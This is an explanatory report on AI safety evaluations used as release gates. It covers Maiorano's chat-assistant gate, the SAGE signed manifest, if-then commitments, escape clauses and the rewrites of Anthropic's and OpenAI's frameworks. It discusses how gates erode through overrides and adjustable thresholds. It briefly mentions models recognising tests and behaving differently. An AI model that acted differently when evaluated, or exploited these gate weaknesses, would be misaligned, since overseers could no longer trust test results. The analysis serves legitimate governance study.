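# Safety evaluations as automated release gates, and the incentives they create

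## How an evaluation becomes a release gate

A release gate is a check that an AI model has to pass before it moves from one stage to the next, for example from training to use by the developer's own staff, or from staff use to the public. The idea comes from software engineering, where teams run automatic tests on every change to a program and don't ship a version that fails. AI developers use release gates for quality control, such as checking that a chatbot still answers customers properly after an update, and for safety. Safety checks cover both what a model could help a malicious user do, such as mount a cyberattack, and what the model might do unprompted once it has tools and network access.

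A gate differs from other testing because a bad score holds the product back. When the score only goes into a report, a company can publish the report and ship anyway. A gate gives everyone with a stake in the launch an interest in the score, which they can improve by making the model safer or by making the test easier to pass. Much of the disagreement over how binding gates should be is about which of the two a given design encourages.

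### Tests that inform and tests that block

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A monitor runs continuously once a model is in use and raises an alarm when it detects certain behaviour. Neither stops anything by itself, but either becomes a gate when someone ties its result to a binding rule that can halt a release.

Whether an evaluation blocks a release can depend on how the pipeline is configured. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes three layers of tests for a commercial chat assistant. In the first, the software asks single questions and grades the answers. In the second, it holds short conversations that move between topics, and in the third, it simulates users who each have a task to complete. The written rule requires a passing verdict from all three layers before a release. In the actual pipeline, only the single-question layer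 works as an automatic gate, and even there blocking is an optional setting. The other two layers produce reports for whoever makes the release decision by hand.

This matters because the layers catch different faults. In 4 of 15 wandering conversations, the assistant gave an acceptable first answer but then completely lost track of the conversation, scoring 0 out of 5. Single-question tests cannot detect this failure, so a build with it goes through unless a person reads the report and acts on it.

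### Where a gate can stand

While training a large language model, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model, and can test each one. A gate at this stage determines whether training may continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports a similar step in August, when the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning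 run on hold while smaller runs supplied more evidence about the model's behaviour.

The next boundary is between the research environment and the company's own employees. It is easy to overlook because no customer sees the model at this stage, but staff use can give a model access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as a misuse filter, an access limit or a security control. Before employees get a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. A well-behaved model could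 therefore fail the review because its monitors are not good enough. OpenAI can also withdraw access after a model has passed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff use of one model after failures that its earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access once it had built new tests and safeguards.

EconoTimes reports that for public release, OpenAI adds safety tests and examines the alerts from staff use. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

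After release, a developer may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, connect a new tool or loosen a filter. Any of these changes can invalidate earlier test results, so each update can face its own gate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly includes post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. But if a model already in use fails a gate, the developer can only restrict it or restore an earlier version. If the developer has let the public download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can't do either to the downloaded copies.

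### Gates on capability and gates on behaviour

A high score triggers a gate on dangerous capability. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt, and then tests whether the model has reached it. Laboratories usually set these thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the associated risks before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

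In September 2026 OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for cybersecurity, to a model named Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model received this rating because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating raised the standard that the safeguards had to meet, but did not lead OpenAI to cancel the product.

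A gate on behaviour or safeguards blocks release when the score is too low, because the model gives too many harmful answers or too many attacks get past the filter. Often a capability test first determines which safeguards a model must have, and later tests then check whether those safeguards hold.

A developer in a hurry therefore wants a low score on capability and a high score on behaviour. Lazy testing helps produce both, and so leads to an earlier launch. Testers who give a model poor tools and little time will underestimate what it can do, and testers who spend one afternoon attacking a filter will find few ways past it.

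### The parts of an automated gate

An automated gate begins with a test set: the questions, tasks or attacks given to the model. If the people or processes that train the model have seen the tests, a good score may reflect only familiarity, so developers try to keep some tests hidden from them, called held-out tests. Even with held-out tests, a model may recognize that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. A scoring rule then turns each response into a number or a verdict. Fixed code, a human grader or another AI model working from written criteria can apply the rule.

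A build is one version of the model or of the software around it, and the pass mark is the minimum score a build needs to get through the gate. Raising the mark reduces false passes, in which an unsafe build gets through, but increases false blocks, in which a safe build is stopped. Because scores vary by chance from run to run, no mark eliminates both errors.

When a gate uses several measures, a decision rule combines them into one outcome, and some gates have more than two possible outcomes. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) specifies a gate that returns pass, block or throttle. The gate in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which mainly checks where a model's files came from and whether anyone has tampered with them, returns allow, quarantine or block.

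The evaluation must then be able to block a release. In *Building the ethical AI framework of the future*, the gate runs as a job inside the release pipeline, and the build cannot advance while the job fails. The gate returns its verdict with each measure's value, the threshold it had to meet, the rule that applied, fingerprints of the evidence files and an identifier for audits. These make a useful log, since an auditor can use them to work out later why a given build went through.

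Tests break and urgent fixes come up, so most gates also need a route for exceptions. An override is a decision to proceed despite a failed gate, and a waiver, or exception, is a formal override. In a bypass, the release skips a required gate, so there is no failed result on record to explain. Erosion is the loss of a gate's power to stop releases while it remains formally in place, which can happen if overrides become routine or the tests get easier.

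Much of a release gate is defined in configuration files. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) classifies the gate's settings (which benchmarks to run, what thresholds to enforce, which rollout policy to follow) as a configuration artifact within the software supply chain. Anyone who can edit those settings can let a build through without changing it.

### A gate at work: 38 runs of a chat assistant

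*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026), an earlier paper on the same chat assistant, gives an unusually complete account of a working gate. The assistant does marketing analytics, and the gate checks for everyday quality problems far more than for catastrophic ones. For four weeks, every code change that developers merged into the main version triggered the tests on a staging copy. The tests ran 38 times across more than 20 internal releases, while the test set grew from 59 cases to 133. The median run took just under seven minutes.

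The gate uses five measures. Each has a pass mark, and a lower "rollback" line at 70% of the pass mark.

| Measure | What it counts | Pass mark | Rollback line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Test cases completed without a detected fault | at least 80% | below 56% |
| Research context | Multi-turn research tests in which the assistant keeps track of earlier turns | at least 90% | below 63% |
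| Latency | Response time at the 95th percentile | under 15 seconds | none that makes sense |
| Safety | Attack and boundary tests that the assistant handles correctly | at least 95% | below 66.5% |
| Evidence | Answers needing outside information that cite a source | at least 80% | below 56% |

A build gets PROMOTE if all five measures meet their pass marks. It gets ROLLBACK, an immediate rejection, if any measure falls below its rollback line. Any other build gets HOLD and goes to the engineers for manual triage.

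Maiorano describes the 95% mark for safety as near-zero tolerance for guardrail failures. Yet a build that scored 70%, mishandling three in ten of the attacks and other safety tests, would still be above the 66.5% line. Its status would be HOLD, and engineers would use their own judgement to decide whether to ship it.

A gate's code can also have bugs. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix penalizes low values on every measure, including latency, where low is good. As printed, it would have promoted none of the 38 runs, because all of them had response times under 15 seconds. The recorded decisions treat low latency as good, so the live code evidently differs from the pseudocode.

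Of the 38 runs, 36 ended in PROMOTE and two in ROLLBACK. None ended in HOLD, so the human triage step was never tested. The two rejections were runs 1 and 2, in which task success was 100% but only 50% of the relevant answers cited evidence. Some of the later passes were to be expected, because Maiorano had based the thresholds on earlier results. For example, task success had been about 92 to 95%, and its threshold was set 12 to 15 points lower. It is hard to tell from this record whether the gate kept quality up or simply had few problems to catch.

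To see which measures mattered, Maiorano replayed the 38 decisions with parts of the gate removed. All 38 runs would have passed without the evidence measure, while removing the safety measure changed no decision. The run-by-run results suggest why. The safety score was 97% in every run with 59 or 86 tests, 98% in every run with 88 and 96% in every run with 106, so it changed only when the test set changed. The filter may be very stable, or the tests may be too coarse to register a change in the product. The replay is also somewhat circular, because it counts as severe failures the same two builds that the full gate had rejected. It can show which measure caused the rejections, but it cannot confirm that they were right.

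A separate check compared the gate's scoring with outside opinion. Maiorano took 60 individual test cases, 20 that the system had failed and 40 that it had passed, and gave them without the verdicts to two human evaluators and to an AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge and the system agreed on 38 of the 60, or 63.3%. That sounds passable until one allows for luck. Both sides passed most cases, so they would have agreed on about 57.8% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the two sides achieved:

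κ = (0.633 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578) ≈ 0.13

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human evaluators did not agree with the system much more closely, with kappas of 0.17 for one and 0.00 for the other.

Maiorano reads the disagreement as a sign that the two methods complement each other. Of the system's 20 failures, 16 were slow responses and 4 were routing or measurement errors, none of which shows in the text of an answer. That explains well why the judge would have accepted 13 of the failed cases. It explains less well why the judge rejected 9 of the 40 cases that the system had passed, citing faults such as truncated answers, invented product features and stock replies to specific questions. If the judge was right, more than a fifth of the sampled passes had bad answers. But the judge is not fully reliable, since its kappa was 0.44 with one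 human and 0.15 with the other.

The pass marks also changed. In the last five of the 38 runs, latency was between 13.8 and 14.6 seconds, just under the 15-second limit. By the time of the follow-up paper, Maiorano had raised the default limit to 25 seconds, explaining that the test set had grown, and kept 15 seconds as a design target. That reason may be sound, but the limit is a setting in the team's own software, so the team that had to meet it could also change it.

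### A stricter design: the signed manifest

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes a gate with no middle zone. A model may go live only with a signed release manifest, a machine-readable document that ties approval to one exact system. The manifest holds a cryptographic fingerprint of the model together with its prompt, tools and routing. For each of six risk domains, among them cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, and fraud, it records the measured risk *q* and the highest permitted risk *β*. It also carries confirmations that access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval are in place, a list of unresolved findings that block release, and an expiry date. A release is eligible only if

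signature valid AND not expired AND no blocking findings AND all confirmations true AND *q* ≤ *β* in every domain.

Every condition must be met, so a good result in one domain cannot make up for a bad one in another. Independent security and safety approvers must both sign. Any failure leaves the model offline, and any material change to the system voids the approval and requires a new evaluation and new signatures. The controlling software may restrict a live model or restore an approved version, but it cannot approve itself or alter the thresholds.

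Eslamimehr proves that this gate is monotone, meaning that lowering a permitted risk, adding a blocking finding or letting the manifest expire can never make an ineligible release eligible. The proof does not cover changes that loosen the gate. If the approvers sign a new manifest that raises *β* far enough, a release that failed on that domain will pass, so how strict the scheme is depends on the people who hold the signing keys. Eslamimehr checked the release logic on an abstract model with eight states, but the signing and rollback services exist only as specifications, and nobody has tested them in practice under pressure to meet a launch date.

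### Four choices in the design of a gate

Someone has to set the pass mark. The chat assistant's developer set it using the product's own past scores. SAGE records its limits in a document that needs two independent signatures, and a regulator or outside auditor could set them instead. People who work more closely on the product better understand what the tests mean, but they also lose more when a build fails.

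A strict pass mark achieves little if the launch team can waive it. Engineers can release a build from HOLD on their own judgement, but SAGE allows no such discretion and requires a new, fully signed manifest after a failed release.

Designs also differ in what they test. Maiorano's gate tests the behaviour of a whole application, OpenAI's thresholds concern a model's dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's staff-use review also covers the monitors. Each leaves something out. A model can pass every behaviour test and still have abilities that someone who stole its weights could misuse. A low capability score also doesn't show that a model will follow instructions.

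Finally, either a machine or a person can make the decision. A machine can check every code change in seven minutes and apply the same rule even just before a launch. It cannot apply a standard such as "sufficiently minimized", so the OpenAI framework relies on a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders to recommend what safeguards a model needs. People can weigh a failure that no test anticipated, but they can also talk themselves into making an exception.

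## The case for binding gates fixed in advance

Supporters of binding gates worry most about the exceptions a company grants itself when a launch is near. On release day, waiting is certain to hurt the people making the decision, because a rival ships first, revenue slips, and months of their own work sit idle. The harm the gate is meant to prevent may never happen, and if it does, most of the victims will be outsiders. Supporters therefore want to fix the rule before anyone knows whose launch it will stop, and make it hard to change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 post by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it "when the environment is not favourable".

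### The arithmetic of release day

Suppose that a delay would cost a company *D* = $200 million, and that the model has a probability *p* of 1 in 1,000 of causing *H* = $500 billion in damage. The expected harm, *pH*, is $500 million. That is more than the delay costs, so society as a whole would be better off waiting. But the company might bear only a tenth of the harm itself, through lawsuits and lost business. If *s* is that share, its own expected loss is *spH* = $50 million, and it comes out $150 million ahead by releasing. A company that looks only to its own interest releases whenever

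*spH* < *D*.

An earlier promise to wait changes this decision only if breaking the promise costs something. Call that cost *B*. It might consist of lost trust, resignations and angry regulators. The company keeps its promise when

*spH* + *B* > *D*,

so here *B* has to exceed $150 million.

A company may accept a stricter rule years ahead than it would on release day, because the expected cost is lower when it signs. If a delay would cost $200 million and the company sees a 10% chance that the rule will ever cause one, the expected cost at signing is $20 million, and the company gets public credit immediately. For the same reason, companies may sign rules that they will later want to drop.

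Self-deception adds to the problem, because the people who estimate *p* on release day usually want to launch. If they persuade themselves that the risk is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm falls to $50 million and releasing looks right for everyone. Self-deception is harder if they have already agreed on a rule tied to a test result.

### If-then commitments

The standard form of such a rule is the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the company delays release or development until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind that September.

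In that first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It put its own Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at 50% of a list of tasks that test whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help.

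Level 3 came with two gates. Before training a Level 3 model, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal it. Before anyone inside or outside the company used the model, world-class experts had to try to get it to help cause a catastrophe, and fail. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their capabilities advanced faster than its safety measures.

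Anthropic also tried to make its tests trigger well before a model became dangerous. It promised to test a model every time its effective compute (roughly, the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months. It aimed to have the tests trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model that narrowly missed the trigger could then quadruple its effective compute before the next test and still have only about two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

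If a test triggered before the security measures were ready, training would stop while staff checked for a false alarm. If they found one, they would write a better test and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put the security measures for it in place. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

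Anthropic called its main commitments "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

OpenAI included a similar rule in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of them, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In self-improvement, one sign of a Critical model is AI progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months.

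This wording leaves more to the company's judgement than Anthropic's did. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, so no single score triggers the halt. Read literally, the clause also lets the halt end once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, although the framework's rule on safeguards during development still applies. The clause became a practical concern in August 2026, when OpenAI reported the first signs that Astra might be Critical.

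### Other benefits that supporters claim

A fixed rule gives safety work a deadline, because the launch has to wait until the safeguard works. Karnofsky credits this pressure with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The company had to build filters into its live products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and get partners who sell access to its models to run the same filters. These jobs fell to different teams with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like its scaling policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the general pause commitment, but it still describes this forcing effect as a past success. The evidence is an insider's account of one company, and Karnofsky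 is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Outsiders can also check a specific rule more easily than a general promise to be careful. For instance, they can ask whether Anthropic tested its models at every fourfold step, though only the company has the figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to checking whether the company had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that staff had written a report on the safeguards without judging whether the safeguards worked.

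A written rule makes it easier for employees to object. A safety engineer who can show that a launch breaks company policy has a much simpler case than one who has only a general worry and must win an argument with more senior people. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's staff could report violations anonymously, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the officer in charge of the policy could go to members of the board.

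Supporters also hoped that regulators would copy the rules once companies had shown that they worked. By late 2025 such policies were common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and describe the thresholds they use. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice are expected to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit both sets of requirements.

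These provisions largely leave developers to choose their own thresholds. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, concedes that the company's policy failed to get if-then commitments into regulation. Thomas blames a change in the political mood, limited uptake by other companies, and the difficulty of specifying sharp thresholds years in advance.

### Escape clauses

If one careful company pauses and its rivals don't, the pause may do little except put them ahead. METR's original proposal allowed for escape clauses, which let a company loosen its rule if a rival races ahead. METR wanted any company that used one to admit to its staff, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted escape clauses, but on different terms.

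| Policy | When the company may loosen its rule | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent, where AI would help to stop it | Consult government authorities and make the case in public as far as possible |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another frontier developer has passed, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
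| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Judge that loosening does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |

Anthropic's clause widened considerably between 2023 and 2025. The first version covered something close to a wartime emergency, in which the company would need powerful AI to help prevent a catastrophe. By 2025, a commercial competitor with weak safeguards was enough, and Anthropic could act on a forecast that the competitor was about to cross a threshold. Anthropic also changed its justification, reasoning that if someone else was already endangering the world, its own addition to the risk would be small.

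In 2023 Anthropic had rejected similar reasoning. In a footnote on how to measure a model's danger, it excluded rival language models from the comparison "to avoid a 'race to the bottom'" and wrote that another company's dangerous model did not make Anthropic's own acceptable.

The problem with the small-addition argument is that every developer can use it. If ten companies each contribute a tenth of the risk, each can justify continuing by citing the other nine. OpenAI's last condition offers some protection against this. If two companies both adopt it, either may relax toward the other's standard but must stay above it, so they can't take turns lowering their standards. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own. Anthropic's 2025 clause did not require the company to stay above a competitor's standard.

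Anthropic's commitment to delay models under its 2026 policy depends partly on what its competitors do. The company promises to delay its most capable models as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It also promises to do so if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a convincing safety argument, and Anthropic itself has yet to match their precautions. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

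### Can a company bind itself?

The details of an escape clause matter less if the company can rewrite the entire policy, and both companies kept that power. Anthropic's first policy required the board of directors to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. The company also had to publish each change before it took effect. By July 2026, less than three years after the first policy, Anthropic had issued nine versions.

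OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was rewriting the framework in August 2026 as its models approached or reached those levels. The rewrite has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had not yet worked out what Critical safeguards should look like when it wrote the halt clause, but it also means the company was revising its rule just as the rule began to matter.

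Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, pressed this objection after Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. In his view, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, since otherwise they would simply amend the policy. Yet Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. This worked because the sailors had orders to ignore him when he begged to be untied, but Anthropic had given nobody outside the company a comparable role.

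Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the change, thezvi reports, Hubinger maintained that he had described where the lines were and had never claimed they would not move. That is consistent with his words, but a policy whose lines can move loses most of its appeal as a precommitment. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

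Thomas conceded more, accepting that much of the policy's first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. Thomas called this poor judgement, and argued that no version of the policy made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document that the company expected to amend. Thomas still believes that Anthropic follows whatever its published policy requires at the time. If so, outsiders can expect the company not to break its rules in secret, but they can't rely on it to keep the same rules.

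Karnofsky, whom Habryka credits with having been consistent about this from the start, replied that changing the policy was far from easy. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. He also thinks that a public standard can work without being ironclad, because companies will go to some trouble to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. In terms of the earlier inequality, he is saying that *B* was greater than zero. That seems right, given the year of internal work and the headlines about broken promises that followed. But *B* was still too small to keep Anthropic from changing the rule before it had ever had to pause under it.

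Habryka called the old rule unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but said that people who break promises should answer for it. This is a difficulty for the precommitment argument, because one of the company's sharpest critics agreed that this was a bad rule to be bound by. Supporters can reply that Anthropic wrote this particular rule badly, or that the company changed its mind as the burden of following it came closer, as they expect companies to do, so someone else should have had to agree to the change. Anthropic did have to consult the trust, but the trust could not veto the amendment.

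Even a limit that the company can change has some value, because outsiders can see the change. Habryka and others could object to the removal of a specific sentence on the second page of a public document. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new policy's emphasis on public risk reports, but warned that losing yes-or-no thresholds could let danger rise slowly, without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

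## The case for treating evaluations as evidence for a human decision

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite that removed Anthropic's pause commitment, thought that thresholds with automatic consequences were distorting the company's view of its own models. Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, usually on mixed evidence. If a yes obliges the company to stop work for a year, the people deciding have a strong reason to say no. Those who share this view would rather treat test results as evidence, which named people weigh alongside everything else they know before making a decision and explaining it in writing. People could then describe a danger frankly without triggering a shutdown.

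### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

Karnofsky's main example involves two thresholds that Anthropic expected to face next. One concerned weapons of mass destruction, and the other concerned AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross these thresholds within two years. The old policy gave little detail about the safeguards that would then apply, but staff generally took it to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without halting development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic.

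Declaring either threshold crossed could therefore have greatly damaged the company, with little benefit to the public in Karnofsky's opinion. He reports enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, so his account is evidence that the pressure existed, not that it changed a verdict. He was also defending a rewrite, which may have given him a reason to emphasize the pressure, but few people publicly admit that their own employer's risk assessments are subject to it.

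How strong the pressure is depends on what the declaration would cost. Suppose a company that hides a crossed threshold would lose *L* = $1 billion if the truth came out, and that the chance of this is *e*. Looking only to its own interest, the company declares the threshold if

*eL* > *D*,

where *D* is again the cost of the delay that follows. For a $200 million delay, the chance of exposure has to be above 20%. For a pause of several years that costs $10 billion, even certain exposure would not be enough. If the company only has to publish a report, at a cost of $10 million, anything above 1% will do. Unclear evidence makes honesty less likely at any given cost, because *e* falls when outsiders can't prove that the company should have known better.

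Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, especially in biology. Its models eventually passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

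Companies do sometimes treat a threshold as reached even when doing so burdens them. Anthropic switched on its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without knowing whether the risk was high enough to need them. After its Critical rating for Astra, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving the model, and many jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to environments that met the new standard. These cases count against a simple version of Karnofsky's argument. But Anthropic found the Level 3 safeguards manageable, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework that defined its obligations. Neither company faced a verdict that would have forced a halt lasting years.

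### Work that satisfies the text

Karnofsky also thinks fixed requirements led to the wrong priorities in safety work. To meet the Level 3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which slow the copying of files as large as a model's weights. He considers this a fairly good bet but worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

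Staff also disagreed about what the standard demanded. Some thought it required protection against theft by technically sophisticated employees with permission to handle the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded such employees, in which case he thinks Anthropic would probably have met it even without the limits on outgoing data.

The goals for the next level were so distant that they stopped motivating people. Teams could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement wouldn't take effect soon. Karnofsky argues that the work on jailbreaks had gone better because its target was ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a race, where he gets a faster time by aiming for his personal record than for the world record.

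Arguably, Anthropic should have written better requirements, but Karnofsky has become more doubtful that anyone can do this years ahead. The change log in Anthropic's policy shows that the company had already begun to move away from fixed tests in October 2024, when it replaced them with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. The company reasoned that predefined tests might miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. These are real problems for any fixed gate, but staff who can choose the tests after seeing the model can also choose ones that produce the result they want.

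### Stopping while rivals continue

Anthropic's main stated reason for the change was competition. It feared that if it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A pause might still do good by alarming governments into acting. Karnofsky thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic look deluded and probably made it easier for rivals to raise money and hire. He adds that a proposal to slow down is more credible from a company in the lead than from one that has fallen behind. He can imagine favouring a pause in some circumstances, but doesn't think he could define them well enough in advance to promise one.

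Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow its work significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI's pauses later that year are some evidence against this forecast, because they show that a company will stop some of its own work when its security falls short. However, OpenAI stopped only particular jobs rather than development as a whole.

The competition argument holds only if the company making it is more careful than the rivals it would fall behind, and any company can believe that it is. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real. They point out that if only collective action can solve it, Anthropic should, by its own logic, have been pushing harder for regulation.

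### Reports and goals in place of a pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, redefined some capability thresholds and divided the old commitments into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its Level 3 protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic promises to promote but not to follow alone. Security strong enough to stop state-level thieves moved to the second list. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might lower in response to its rivals, and it now starts with weaker ones that it might raise.

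Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap to keep up the pressure on its own staff. The roadmap is a public list of goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable, such as getting better at finding jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic that this will work without the threat of a pause. In his experience, the old policy was effective mainly because everyone in the company knew that its leaders had publicly backed a goal.

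Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and any internal ones that add significant risks of their own. The company's experts describe how a catastrophe could happen, the evidence about each model's abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. They must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Other staff check the draft for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if comparisons with the risk from other developers play a major role in the decision to go ahead.

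A Risk Report does not work as a release gate. Anthropic doesn't have to publish one with each new model, although it must discuss how a significantly more capable public model changes its last analysis. If an internal model falls within the rules, Anthropic has up to 30 days after determining this to provide the discussion, and staff are already using the model by then. Anthropic can also conclude that the risk is high and go ahead anyway.

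Williams and Freund therefore think Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They do not expect a report justifying a risky release to draw the same scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, that breaking the old promise would have. A pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious.

They still came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. As they see it, the company could keep its promise and fall behind, use the escape clause, or drop the promise and say why. Using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even if the added risk was large. They prefer the third option because they value honesty about constraints more than commitments that a company won't follow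 in practice.

The escape clause's temptation remains, because Anthropic can still justify a release partly by comparing its models with its rivals', although the board and the trust now have to agree. The preference for candour also relies on the guess that the old promise would have failed. If that promise had even a modest chance of stopping a dangerous release, the company gave up something of value by dropping it. Anthropic also had options besides a pause it could not sustain and non-binding goals. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding commitments that it could have kept, such as minimum staffing for the work on the Roadmap, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

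### Safety cases

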